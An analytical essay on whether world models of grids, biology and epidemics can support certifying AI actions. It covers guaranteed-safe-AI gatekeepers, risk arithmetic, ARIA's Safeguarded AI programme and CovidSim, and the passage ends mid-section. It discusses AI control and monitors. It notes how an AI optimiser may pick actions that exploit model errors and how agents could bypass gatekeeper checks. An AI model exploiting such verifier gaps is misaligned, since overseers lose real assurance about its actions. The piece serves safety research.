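# Can biology, power grids and computer networks be modelled well enough to certify AI actions?

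## What a guarantee based on a model does and does not promise

Model-based certification is a proposed way of making AI systems safe to act in the physical world. Before an AI system may carry out an action, a checker must use a mathematical model of whatever the action affects to calculate that the probability of harm is below a set limit. The checker examines the proposed action, not the reasoning behind it, so the AI system can remain a black box. The reliability of the result therefore depends on how accurate the model is. Epidemiologists, physiologists, grid engineers and network operators have modelled their systems for decades, and their record gives some idea of how small a risk a checker could justifiably certify.

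Power grids already provide a working example. When a transmission line is about to carry too much current, its operator can pay power stations to change their output. Congestion management of this kind cost Germany €2.9 billion in 2024. The operator can also reroute the power by rearranging switches in a substation, which costs almost nothing, but a grid with thousands of nodes has far more possible switch settings than anyone could try. *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (Westerbeck, Hilfrich and Witthaut, 2026) describes an optimiser that searches them automatically, which planners at two European grid operators were evaluating in May 2026. A genetic algorithm changes switching plans at random and scores tens of thousands of them per second with a simplified calculation of the power flows. A separate program then recalculates the most promising plans with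 the full alternating-current equations. For each line, it finds the heaviest load the line would carry after any one of a long list of outages, and compares that load with the line's limit. Plans that pass this check go to a human operator, and the whole process takes no more than 15 minutes.

Suppose the optimiser proposes opening one switch in a substation, and the checker approves the plan. The approval covers steady flows on the grid as forecast. It does not cover the seconds after the switch opens, when generators may swing against one another, or the currents that a short circuit would cause. Those calculations take too long, so Westerbeck and colleagues leave them to the operators. Some overloads may also remain after approval, and the planners expect to remove them later by paying power stations to change their output.

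In *Grid-Agent* (Zhang, Saber and colleagues, 2025), a language model suggests switch operations, a power-flow program tries them on a copy of the network, and a validator either approves the result or restores the earlier state. Four of the six language models tested cleared every violation in every scenario, on benchmark networks of 14 to 69 nodes. Zhang and colleagues write that these mechanisms provide "the essential safety guarantees" for critical uses, but the validator only examined the copy. *AgentiGrid* (2026) uses a wider check, which also runs on a model. Its agent solves for the steady state of a 10,000-node grid and then simulates a brief short circuit starting from that solution.

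### The three parts of a guarantee

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out the general form of this idea under the name "guaranteed safe AI". The approach requires three components. A *world model* is a mathematical description of how a system responds to an action. A *safety specification* states precisely which outcomes are unacceptable and how probable they are allowed to be. A *verifier* is a program or procedure that uses the world model to check an action against the specification. For the switching order, the world model consists of the alternating-current equations, data on the lines, and a forecast of supply and demand. The specification is the set of line limits under every listed outage, and the verifier is the program that works through the outages.

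If the three together give a justified upper limit on the probability that the action violates the specification, the result is a *bounded-risk guarantee*. The switching checker does not provide this guarantee, because it tests each plan on only one forecast and returns no probability.

The formal definition in Dalrymple and colleagues also requires the world model to include every future effect that matters to the specification and, where feasible, to err on the side of allowing too many outcomes. They rank world models by how much safety each kind would give if it worked. Level 0 has no world model, only the assumptions implicit in the training data. Level 1 is a trained black-box simulator. Level 2 is a machine-learned generator of causal models, which people can test against models from the scientific literature. At Level 3, human experts fully audit the causal models. Level 4 requires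 a formal proof that the model is a sound abstraction of fundamental physical laws. Level 5 uses no model and instead requires the specification to hold in every possible world.

Dalrymple and colleagues expect models that engineers write by hand, including epidemic simulators, to reach Level 4 or 5. That seems too high. A grid model contains demand forecasts and equipment records that nobody could derive from physics by formal proof, so by the paper's definitions it belongs nearer Level 3, and an epidemic simulator hardly belongs higher. People disagree about whether anyone can build good enough world models for such systems.

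### The vocabulary of model error

Engineers distinguish whether a program solves its equations correctly from whether those equations describe the world. Babuška and Oden (2006), in *The Reliability of Computer Predictions*, held that people can answer the first question with a high degree of confidence, and that the second is the major bottleneck. The table gives the terms for both questions and for the ways a model can be wrong.

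| Term | Meaning | Example, for an order to open a switch in a substation |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | Showing that a program or calculation does what its mathematical description says | Engineers run the power-flow program on a three-node network and compare the result with a solution by hand |
| Validation | Testing whether a model matches the real system closely enough for a stated use | They compare predicted line flows with meter readings after earlier switching orders |
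| Uncertainty quantification | Working out how uncertain a model's outputs are, given what is uncertain about its inputs and its form | They repeat the calculation with a thousand plausible wind forecasts and look at the spread |
| Parametric uncertainty | Uncertainty about the values of a model's inputs | A line's resistance varies with its temperature, which nobody has measured today |
| Structural error | Error from processes that the model leaves out or represents wrongly, whatever its input values | A steady-state model contains no oscillations |
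| Scenario uncertainty | Uncertainty about the conditions in which people will apply the model, such as policy or behaviour | A new tariff changes when households charge their cars |
| Irreducible model error | Model error that no data or computing available before the decision could remove | Clouds arrive over the solar parks an hour earlier than any forecast could have shown |
| Coverage | The share of real outcomes that fall inside a model's stated uncertainty intervals | Intervals that should catch 95 flows in 100 catch only 80, so coverage is 80% |
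| Sound overapproximation | A model loose enough that everything the real system can do is among the behaviours it allows | The model lets each wind farm produce anything from zero to its physical maximum |
| Context of use | The specific question and conditions for which experts have judged a model credible | The model is credible for overloads a day ahead, but not for short circuits |
| Runtime monitor | A device that compares live data with the model and triggers a safe fallback when they disagree | The switch closes again if the measured flow strays too far from the predicted one |

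Parametric uncertainty is the easiest kind to treat, because a modeller can vary an input and see how the output changes. But varying the inputs of a steady-state model will never produce an oscillation. A modeller can therefore report a narrow, carefully calculated uncertainty interval even when the equations omit the main danger.

### The risk that the proof leaves over

Call a model sound for an action if the real system's response stays within what the model allows, so that a bound proved inside the model also holds outside it. Write H for harm, meaning that the action violates the specification in reality, and S for the event that the model is sound for this action. The laws of probability then give

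P(H) = P(H | S) × P(S) + P(H | not S) × P(not S).

The proof supplies a limit b on P(H | S). Since P(S) cannot exceed 1, the part of the sum in which the model is sound comes to at most b. Nothing in the proof limits P(H | not S), so a cautious assessor sets it to 1. That leaves

P(H) ≤ b + P(not S).

The probability of harm is at most the bound proved inside the model plus the probability that the model is unsound for this action. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) recommended the same conservative step for computers in aircraft and nuclear plants, which was to treat the system as failing whenever an assumption behind its safety analysis is false.

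If a proof limits the risk to one in a million but there is a 5% chance that the model is unsound, the total risk is at most 0.050001, or about one in twenty. A proof a thousand times tighter would lower that limit only to 0.050000001, while halving the chance that the model is unsound would nearly halve it. So once the proof's bound is well below the chance that the model is unsound, tightening the proof further barely lowers the total limit.

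It is reasonable to allow a 5% chance that the model is unsound. Littlewood and Strigini consider how much to trust the next product of a method that has succeeded every time so far. If we start out knowing nothing about the method, the expected chance that its next product succeeds is (n+1)/(n+2) after n successes in n attempts. A modelling team's first 18 models would all have to be sound before the expected chance for the next one reached 95%.

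The example counts every unsound model as a harm, though plenty of wrong models lead to harmless actions. If only one unsound approval in a hundred did harm, the risk would still be about one in 2,000, some 500 times the proved bound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, work through a similar case with a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If the report's argument has one chance in a thousand of containing a flaw, and the catastrophe has one chance in a thousand of happening if it does, the probability of catastrophe is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. They consider the objection that a hidden flaw could as easily mean that the true risk is lower, and answer that almost any other value is higher when the stated probability is already so small.

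Caution is also needed when an AI system proposes the actions. An optimiser that searches thousands of candidates for the few that score best in the model will tend to pick candidates that score well because the model is wrong about them. Dalrymple and colleagues raise this danger, under the name of Goodhart's law, for safety specifications. A proxy for harm may track harm in ordinary cases but stop tracking it once something optimises against the proxy. The same danger applies to world models. The relevant P(not S) is the one for actions that the optimiser chose and the verifier passed, and it may be much higher than the model's average error rate suggests.

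The inequality also assumes that the verifier works and that the specification names the right harms, and each assumption needs its own allowance for error. Ord and colleagues separate an argument's theory, model and calculations for this reason. They estimate about a one-in-a-thousand chance of error in a simple calculation, based partly on hospital dosing errors. Machine-checked proofs can reduce the allowance for calculation errors far below that, but they can't detect that a specification omits a harm such as short circuits.

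### A thousand actions in a row

An AI system that runs a grid acts repeatedly, and small chances of error in the world model add up over many steps. Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for this in a footnote. Suppose the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the verifier has proved that the system's policy satisfies the specification over n steps inside the model. The policy should then satisfy the specification in reality with probability at least (1−ε)^n.

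If a model is right 99.9% of the time (ε = 0.001), the chance of at least one violation over 1,000 steps can be as high as 63%. A system that issues one switching order an hour reaches 1,000 steps in about six weeks. With ε = 0.000001, the chance of a violation over the same number of steps is at most 0.1%.

The formula assumes that the proof inside the model is absolute, and it counts every model error as a violation. It also needs ε to cap the chance of an error at each step *given that none has happened yet*. If ε caps only the chance at each step taken alone, the worst-case chance of no error is 1−nε, which is zero for ε = 0.001 and 1,000 steps. Real model errors are also rarely spread evenly. A grid model that leaves out oscillations may be right for months of mild weather and then wrong for every order on the day when the grid is under strain, so an ε averaged over the year would describe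 neither period.

### How much evidence a small ε needs

Suppose someone tries to establish ε through trials that compare the model's predictions with what happens after each action. If the trials are independent and the model fails each one with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1−p)^n. This equals 0.05 when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after n trials without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure probability is about 3/n.

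So ε = 0.001 takes 3,000 trials without a failure, or four months at one an hour. Reaching ε = 0.000001 takes three million, or more than 340 years. The trials also would not be independent, since orders on the same grid in the same winter share weather and faulty data.

Dalrymple and colleagues use the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without the test driver stepping in, and infer that its failure rate is "probably" below one in a million miles. But a car that failed once per million miles on average would still have a 37% chance of completing the test without a failure, and at 95% confidence the upper limit on the failure rate is three in a million miles. They also raise a more serious problem. Other drivers may become more aggressive around such cars once they are used to them, and the trials would then no longer reflect actual road conditions.

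In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) applied this arithmetic to a target common in aviation, a failure probability of one in a billion for a ten-hour mission. A system that just meets this target fails on average once in ten billion hours, so waiting for a single failure would take about 1.14 million years with one copy on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. They also examined finding bugs, fixing them and extrapolating the trend. For six experimental programs, finding just the last bug that had to be fixed to reach the target would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

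Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion using Bayesian reasoning. An observer who starts with no opinion and watches a program run for t hours without failure should give even odds that it will run for another t hours. To claim a median life of a billion hours, that observer has to watch it run for a billion hours without failure. An observer who claims a million hours after testing for only a thousand must have more or less believed the claim beforehand. Debugging also has diminishing returns, because the faults that cause the most frequent failures are usually found and fixed first. In one command and control system, total testing time was 22 times the mean time between failures reached by then after 40 failures, and 70 times after 130.

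Butler and Finelli make an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely and that testers can run much faster than real time. With one input a month and a tenth of a second per test, they estimate that testing would take 16 days. An AI system that plans switching orders seems to fit this exception, and computers are much faster now than when they wrote. But testing it that quickly requires a world model in place of the grid. Millions of simulated orders can show that the planner behaves well in the simulation, but they add no evidence that the simulation resembles the grid. Checking that requires data from the grid, which still runs in real time.

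Another way to reduce the risk of relying on a flawed model is to combine independent lines of evidence. Ord and colleagues note that a second argument, if it is independent of the first, reduces the chance that both are flawed. Checking an AI action against two separately built world models might help in the same way, but experience with software gives some reason for doubt. Littlewood and Strigini review experiments in which separate teams wrote versions of the same program, in the hope that the versions would fail on different inputs. Reliability improved, but by much less than independence would imply, partly because some inputs are hard for every team. Two grid models that use the same equipment records and leave out the same oscillations would also fail together.

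### Why a good fit to past data is not enough

Counting trials assumes that the future will resemble the trials. *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz, 1994) is the best-known criticism of that assumption for scientific models. It is about models of groundwater and rock chemistry, and was written when US agencies wanted to use such models to show that a nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain would stay safe.

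Oreskes and colleagues begin with the difference between closed and open systems. In a closed system, such as a mathematical proof, symbols have fixed meanings and nothing from outside can upset the result. A model of an aquifer is open, because its inputs are only partly known, its measurements rest on their own assumptions, and processes that the modellers left out can affect the outcome. Failed predictions show that something is wrong with the model, but successful ones don't show that it is right, since a quite different model might have produced the same output, and two errors in one model can cancel each other unnoticed. Oreskes and colleagues conclude that people can verify a piece of code but never a model of a natural system, which agreement with data can only confirm to some degree.

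They also had practical evidence. Hydrologists commonly fit a model to one half of their data and then "verify" it on the other half. The model nearly always needs more adjustment at that stage, so the second half becomes part of the fitting. The 3/n rule counts only trials that nobody has used to tune the model, so data used this way don't count. Hydrologists have also checked supposedly validated groundwater models against what happened years later. In a review of five such audits, none of the models had predicted the future accurately, either because it misrepresented the system or because conditions changed in ways its makers had not foreseen.

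The argument is logically hard to fault, but it proves less than people often assume. It applies to every empirical claim, including the law of gravity, so we cannot use it to tell a reliable model from a poor one. It does establish that P(not S) is never zero and that fitting a model to past data cannot settle how large it is. That has to come from a record of predictions, and such records differ greatly between fields. Oreskes and colleagues also use "validation" in a stronger sense than the table above. They object to the claim that a model represents the real processes, whereas a certifier needs only a model that is close enough for a stated use.

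Sound overapproximation partly answers the objection. A model that only has to *contain* the real behaviour need not identify the true mechanism, and it can include several rival mechanisms at once. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating human behaviour this way. The world model allows a whole set of possible behaviours, and the verifier must show that the action is safe under each of them. However, fewer actions can be shown to be safe under a looser model, and there may be none if the model includes every conceivable reaction. Whether the set contains everything the system can do also remains an empirical question, and the doubts about open systems apply to it too.

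### How aviation certifies what it cannot measure

Civil aviation has faced these limits for decades. US rules require fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion flight hours. This demand is not absurd, since for a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years it amounts to roughly a one in ten chance of a single such failure. But the figure excludes software faults. The committees behind the avionics software standard, DO-178, looked for a numerical target for software errors but gave up because they concluded that no method at the time gave figures trustworthy enough for certification. The standard prescribes good practice and documentation instead. Littlewood and Strigini argued that the rules require a very low failure probability, that nobody can prove a system has achieved it, and that certifiers therefore use another method that is insufficient.

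An approved flight computer thus carries no certified failure rate for its software. A bounded-risk guarantee for an AI action would go beyond what aviation certification requires of flight software, and it would have to cover a model of the outside world as well as a program.

Eighteen years later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, found their basic message still valid. Defenders of the standard had begun to cite their work as proof that certification without numbers was correct, which was not what they had meant. They wanted claims to state the uncertainty openly by giving both a failure rate and the degree of confidence that the system achieves it, which may turn out to be low. They also observed that evidence of careful development is evidence that a program may contain no faults, but provides little evidence for any particular failure rate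 above zero. They complained that no one had systematically collected figures on how often a "proved" property later turns out to be false.

The British nuclear industry instead limited how reliable a safety analysis could assume software to be. Under its guidelines in the early 1990s, an analysis could not assume that critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, however good the evidence. If a system had to be safer than that, designers had to add separate protective equipment. Under a similar rule, a grid's safety analysis would treat a switching order with a proved risk of one in a million as having a risk of one in 10,000. The remaining factor of 100 would have to come from protection that does not depend on the model, such as relays that disconnect an overloaded line whatever the planner had calculated.

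## The British programme to certify AI actions in the physical world

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public body that funds high-risk research, has been trying to build guarantees of this kind since 2024. Its programme, Safeguarded AI, has a budget of £59 million and runs until the end of 2027. The first director was David Dalrymple, lead author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Nora Ammann, a co-author, has since taken over. The programme aimed to show that an AI system with a proven limit on its risk could help run something like a power grid. By May 2026, ARIA had cancelled the stage that would have attempted this and turned to software security.

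### The plan of 2024

In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's founding thesis, Dalrymple (2024) argued that the usual safety tests cannot support a guarantee. If an AI model gives no dangerous answers to a list of questions, its developer learns little about how it would answer others. Dalrymple proposed a "gatekeeper" instead. AI systems would help scientists write a safety specification and a mathematical model of the part of the world relevant to a task, and people would review every change to either. Another AI system would then search for a proof that a controller meets the specification. A simple, formally verified program would check the proof, so people would not have to trust the AI that found it, but they would still have to trust the world model, which Dalrymple calls the certificate's "root of trust".

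The thesis contains an example of a specification. In words, it reads

P(someone is harmed when the AI acts, but would not be harmed if it did nothing) < 1/10,000.

To check this, the verifier runs the world model twice with the same unknowns, such as weather and equipment faults. The AI acts in one run and does nothing in the other. Only one of these happens in reality, so no trial can directly test the model's prediction for the other. Even if trials could, the 3/n rule would require 30,000 independent trials without a failure to support a limit of one in 10,000. At one trial an hour, that would take almost three and a half years.

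Dalrymple also set criteria for choosing the first uses. A field should be "known in principle", meaning that scientists broadly agree on how it works and can measure it in enough detail. The difficulty should come from the number of parts involved. The field should also be "predictable in principle", so that small errors about the starting state do not ruin the forecast. These criteria are sensible, and power dispatch and delivery routing plausibly meet them. But the areas under consideration also included infectious disease and the weather. Weather is a textbook example of sensitivity to the starting state, and the course of an epidemic depends on how people respond to it.

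Dalrymple also hoped that a convincing demonstration would persuade governments and companies to agree to use superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees. In a simplified game-theoretic model, such an agreement could hold if the work took less than 15 years and, during that time, yielded more than 5% of the value that unconstrained AI would.

### What the first projects produced

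ARIA (2024) offered £5.4 million to ten teams for the first phase of applications, with £8.4 million to follow in a second phase about a year later. The call invited proposals on energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications, among other uses. Nine teams were at work by April 2025, two of them led by the University of Oxford, according to the university's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). The first phase was mainly for groundwork, in which teams were to find out what users needed, collect data, draft models and specifications by hand, and design tests for later models and controllers.

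One of these projects, SAILS, concerns the supply of medicines. Its leaders, from the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built a library of mathematical models of supply processes, and identified the most promising uses. They are now working with industrial partners. The programme's web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, reports this work but gives no figure for how accurately the models predict late deliveries or shortages. Without one, a certifier could not estimate P(not S), the chance that the model is unsound for a given action. A second phase that used controllers in real operations would have been the natural place to measure the models' accuracy.

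### The cancellations and ARIA's reasons for them

ARIA stopped the machine-learning part of the programme first. It had planned to give one non-profit organisation £18 million to develop AI systems skilled at modelling and proof from the beginning of 2026 to the end of 2027, and had already paid several teams to prepare full proposals. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an interview ARIA published in November 2025, Dalrymple explained that each of the last four or five leading AI models had been more capable than expected, and that general-purpose models would therefore soon have many of the skills the money was meant to buy. Dalrymple had already thought it more likely than not that ARIA would choose no applicant, and ARIA called off the selection shortly before applications closed.

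ARIA next dropped the second phase for cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical equipment. It explained that the applications were meant to demonstrate a safer way to deploy powerful AI than offering it to everyone through a general-purpose chat service. That made most sense if developers might still hold back their riskiest models, and ARIA concluded that events had disproved this hypothesis. The first-phase projects continue to their planned end, and ARIA said it might extend a few that had made exceptional progress.

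In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann gives two reasons for the new direction. AI had advanced faster than expected, so the £18 million went into tools for modelling and proof that any AI system could use. International agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient.

ARIA has not said that grids or clinical trials proved too hard to model, and the cancellations are only weak evidence that they did. Ammann still names grid balancing, supply chains and clinical trial design among the intended benefits, and leaves open another call for applications in 2027. However, the new order of work runs from software to hardware, then to physical systems and scientific models, which is roughly the order in which models become harder to check. In the November interview Dalrymple said that feedback loops are much faster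 in information technology. He was arguing for getting results sooner, but the point also applies to modelling, since a team can attack a program thousands of times in a week, far faster than it can test a grid model. Whatever the reason for the change, the programme was designed to show whether a physical system can be modelled well enough to certify an AI's actions, and it may well end without doing so.

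### From correctness to consistency

The revised thesis does cite the difficulty of modelling for some fields. Ammann writes that the goal in epidemiology, climate science, ecology and macroeconomics is models that people can audit and combine more easily, "not certified autonomy". The evidence in these fields is varied and the causes are uncertain, which may require "shifting the verification target from correctness to consistency".

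The thesis does not define either word. In the usual sense, a model is consistent if its parts do not contradict one another or the data given to it. A checker could confirm that a hospital model and an epidemic model assume the same population, or that no patient recovers before being infected. Such checks catch real mistakes, and they become more valuable as AI systems produce models faster than people can read them.

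But two consistent models can predict different results from the same action. Suppose both reproduce the infections recorded so far, but a recent fall is due to immunity in one and to people staying at home in the other. The first predicts that reopening workplaces will do little harm, and the second predicts a new wave. Both would pass a consistency check, though at least one is wrong. Consistency therefore puts no limit on P(not S) and cannot yield a bounded-risk guarantee for reopening. Dalrymple's 2024 plan listed decision support for epidemics as a possible use of a gatekeeper. Under the new target, the programme drops its promise about the outside world for that field, at least for now.

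### The bet on software

In 2026 ARIA invited teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs of its main security properties. Teams work in eight-week cycles, and an independent group attacks what they produce. After the first call closed on 1 July, ARIA backed eight projects with £22 million. They range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. The programme page gives the projects' aims but no results yet. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* advertised a follow-on call offering £2.5 million to £3.5 million per team, with a cut-off on 31 October 2026.

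AI has made this kind of work much easier. The main example in Ammann's *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (2026), a letter inviting applications, is a benchmark of more than 12,000 specifications. Ordinary AI models wrote verified code for 82% of the tasks in one proof language but only 27% in another. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that by October the AI model Claude had proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

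Software is easier to verify than a supply chain because the program itself can be inspected. But Ammann acknowledges that a proof is only as strong as its specification and assumptions, which remain hard to get right for a real system. Saxe (2026), in *Even superintelligent AI can’t just fix all the security bugs*, goes further and argues that specifications never perfectly capture what people want, and that modern programs run as parts of larger systems whose owners do not share their code with one another. A verifier therefore has to make assumptions about the parts it cannot see, much as a grid operator does about a neighbour's equipment.

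### The dispute over world models

Critics had raised the modelling problem before ARIA changed course. Andrew Dickson wrote the fullest critique. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who has maintained a software-testing library with about a million users, argued the case more briefly in a talk. Ammann replied to both, as did Steve Omohundro, another co-author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*.

Dickson mainly objects that proofs apply to symbols and not to the world. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used a formal tool to verify that its landing software would not fail through its own bugs, but this did not guarantee that the rover would land. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and according to one analysis Dickson cites, software accounts for only about a fifth of the risk. Hatfield-Dodds argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that a world model only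 moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend that effort working out directly what could go wrong.

Ammann replies that the model need not be exact. It can set an upper limit on a temperature, such as 50 degrees, without predicting the exact value, and a proof can rely on that limit if it holds. This is called sound overapproximation. Ammann adds that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that this one at least makes them explicit, so people can inspect them. That is a real advantage over a safety test with unstated assumptions, but the 50-degree limit still needs its own evidence.

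Hatfield-Dodds does not accept that anyone can build a model that is both loose enough to be sound and tight enough to be useful. Ammann also proposes a runtime monitor, with a safer controller to fall back on. Hatfield-Dodds thinks monitoring is a good idea, but finds it odd that people who believe they have a guarantee would want it. A monitor does make sense if the guarantee is conditional, because the proof then limits the risk only while the model holds. The word "guaranteed" does suggest something stronger, so that part of the criticism is fair.

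They also disagree about how much data the models need. Dickson says a precise prediction needs a precise starting state, and a map of about a millionth of a human brain filled 1.4 petabytes. Ammann answers that loose predictions need less data, citing a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The contact between ball and rubber was the hardest part to model, and the engineers approximated it with three extra springs. Ammann says the robot played well enough to beat most people, but that the approximation had no certified error limit. The example shows that a crude model can support good average performance. A robot can also lose a point with little harm done and play again, which gives its makers thousands of chances to find the model's faults.

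Dickson and Ammann disagree about how strong a guarantee must be to be useful. Dickson argues that a 1% chance of producing something dangerous is far too high for a DNA synthesis machine, especially when people will try to misuse it, and suspects that even 50% confidence would take nearly as much modelling as certainty. Ammann argues that the choice is not just between certainty and mere estimates, since proofs can establish many degrees of assurance. Both can be right for different uses, since a 1% risk may be tolerable for a late delivery but not for the release of a pathogen.

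Dickson also doubted that AI would help soon enough, because experts had already put millions of hours into modelling biology and physics, and adding many more expert-level workers might not be decisive. Ammann and Omohundro expected AI to speed up formal work greatly. Later developments, such as the 123 libraries, support their view on proofs. But Dickson's doubt was mainly about modelling and measurement, and finding proofs faster does not supply missing sensor measurements or reveal how people will behave in an emergency. Ammann hopes that AI assistants will also help experts write models and find gaps in them, with people auditing the result.

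Even a correct proof may describe a different machine from the one in use. Dickson notes that a buyer cannot easily tell whether the wiring matches the design or whether someone has added a back door. Ammann proposes tying the certificate to the system with cryptography and tamper-resistant hardware, but this still requires trusting the hardware. Ammann's 2026 thesis still treats this as an open problem.

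Hatfield-Dodds also argues that large neural networks are far too big to verify. Ammann largely agrees, but the gatekeeper doesn't need to verify the network because it checks only the actions the AI proposes. Omohundro builds on this and wants powerful AI systems that have no goals of their own, accept formally stated problems and return solutions with proofs. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that the world will stay with such tools. Anyone can turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next action and feeding the answer to a robot. The gatekeeper would have to check every robot's actions before they are carried out, and no proof about the tool can ensure that this happens.

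### Where Ammann thinks the method fits

Ammann says the method suits fields that scientists understand well and that chaos (the growth of tiny differences in the starting state into large ones) does not dominate. Examples include electrical grids, supply chains and the management of research. Ammann concedes that the method suits problems less well when they depend on what individual people do, unless individual differences average out. It does not suit chatbots, because nobody can formally specify safety for open-ended conversation.

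The claim is partly convincing for grids. The laws of power flow are not in doubt, and demand averages out when people act independently. If a million households each run a one-kilowatt appliance half the time, total demand is about 500 megawatts and rarely strays from that by more than one megawatt. But the averaging fails when households act together. A cheap tariff that starts at midnight could lead them all to switch on their appliances at once, doubling demand. A sound model must account for every such common cause, as well as the fast oscillations that steady-state checks leave out.

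Hatfield-Dodds sees a deeper inconsistency in the advocates' case. They limit the method to closed, well-understood fields when they discuss feasibility, but argue for its importance by saying that the world needs rigorous guarantees for advanced AI in general. Ammann replies that many narrow uses can add up to wide coverage, and that securing critical infrastructure would reduce the harm that hostile people or AI systems could do. This is a good case for protecting infrastructure, but it does not extend the guarantee to the tasks Ammann has excluded, which include much of what people now use AI for.

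### Certifying that a virus is harmless

The two sides disagreed most directly over biology. Omohundro and the physicist Max Tegmark had suggested in a paper that DNA synthesis machines should work only with a proof of safety. Dickson took this to require simulating the whole human body over years, whereas the best simulation of a single very simple cell in 2022 covered 20 minutes. Hatfield-Dodds said this would amount to a thousand years' worth of progress in microbiology.

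Ammann proposed certifying a virus as harmless if it cannot enter human cells, and so cannot infect them, because predicting how ill a virus will make someone is infeasible. A checker could compare each of the virus's proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells, and certify the virus if no pair would let it in. This is an overapproximation, and Ammann points out that it would also reject some useful gene therapies.

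The argument has the right form, but it needs several strong assumptions. The list of human surface proteins would have to be complete for all cell types and all people. It would have to be impossible for a combination of proteins to allow entry when no single pair does. Entry into human cells would have to be the only route to harm, and the virus would have to stay unchanged after testing. The comparisons would also have to be extremely reliable. For example, 10 viral proteins and 1,000 surface proteins would require 10,000 comparisons. If the separate chances of error are added up, keeping the total chance of a missed route below one in 10,000 requires each comparison to have at most a one in 100 million chance of wrongly reporting "no entry". By the 3/n rule, showing this for a prediction method would take about 300 million laboratory tests without a miss. Hatfield-Dodds also notes that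 biologists do not know what much of human RNA does, so there is reason to doubt that any list of relevant mechanisms is complete.

Omohundro says that in the original proposal, a biosafety board would approve a list of sequences and the machine would make only those. He says critics misread this as a machine that judges whether a sequence is safe. The designers would have to prove only that the machine compares each request with the list correctly and that nobody can bypass the comparison. Both proofs concern a device that people built, so neither requires a prediction about the human body.

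The board still makes the biological judgement and can make mistakes, and the proof does not establish that its approvals are right. Researchers would also have to wait for approval before making a new sequence, even a harmless one.

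## CovidSim and the advice behind Britain's first lockdown

Laboratory tests might show whether a virus can enter human cells, but its spread also depends on how people behave. In March 2020 the British government had to decide how tightly to restrict daily life to slow Covid-19. Some of the advice it received came from CovidSim, a simulation that Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial College London had adapted from an older model for planning against influenza pandemics. Other researchers later measured how uncertain its predictions were and compared them with the deaths that followed.

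### How the simulation works

The program builds a simulated population of Great Britain from census data and places people in households, schools and workplaces. An infected person can pass the virus on at home, school or work, or in the wider community, where the chance of contact depends on distance. *Report 9* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020) puts about a third of infections at home, a third in schools and workplaces, and a third in the community. In its central case, each infected person at first infects 2.4 others, a number epidemiologists call R0, and 0.9% of infected people die. Ferguson's team set the number of early infections so that simulated deaths matched the deaths recorded by 14 March 2020.

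In the model, each measure against the virus changes how often people meet. Social distancing of the whole population, for example, cuts contacts at work by 25% and in the community by 75%, but raises contacts at home by 25%. Half of households with a sick member comply with a 14-day quarantine. Ferguson and colleagues chose values they considered plausible and mostly pessimistic, but nobody had yet seen how people in Britain would respond to such rules.

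In one scenario, social distancing and school closures begin once hospitals find more than 60 new Covid cases a week in intensive care, and pause when the number falls below 15. This resembles a runtime monitor because the policy responds to live data. Ferguson and colleagues judged such policies more robust to uncertainty than measures of fixed length. But hospital figures take two to three weeks to reflect a change in policy. In *Witness Statement of Professor Neil Ferguson*, Ferguson (2023) recalls estimating in late March 2020 that the epidemic was doubling about every four days. At that rate infections grow 11-fold in two weeks and 38-fold in three, so the trigger has to be far below the number of patients that hospitals can treat.

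### The advice of March 2020

Report 9, published on 16 March 2020, predicted that if nobody changed their behaviour, 81% of people would catch the virus and 510,000 would die in Great Britain, though it described this scenario as unlikely. Isolating the sick, quarantining their households and keeping the over-70s apart from others would halve the deaths. Even then, peak demand for intensive care would be at least eight times what hospitals could supply.

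Imperial College's Report 9 concluded that the only viable strategy was suppression, which means pushing the average number of new infections per case below one and keeping it there until a vaccine arrives. It projected between 5,600 and 48,000 deaths over two years if the government combined social distancing, case isolation, household quarantine and school closures. The total depended on R0 and on how many intensive care cases triggered distancing and school closures.

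The government announced voluntary restrictions the same day and a compulsory lockdown a week later. CovidSim was only part of the reason. Ferguson says the government's scientific advisers changed course on 16 March partly because new intensive-care data suggested the epidemic was further advanced than they had thought.

### Varying 19 of 940 inputs

Imperial College later released the files behind the report's results. Ferguson, Nedjati Gilani and Laydon note in *CovidSim Report 9* that the files received a certificate for reproducibility. That is reassuring about the arithmetic, but it doesn't show that the model's predictions were accurate. Ferguson adds that formal verification is rarely feasible except for the simplest epidemic models.

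Report 9 gave a single figure for each scenario. Wouter Edeling and colleagues, whose work the Dutch research institute CWI described in 2021, measured how much uncertainty in the inputs changes such figures. They counted 940 inputs, many of them inactive, such as those for vaccination. With advice from the Imperial team, they examined 60 in exploratory rounds and kept the 19 that mattered most. They gave each a range based on data or expert opinion and treated every value in the range as equally likely.

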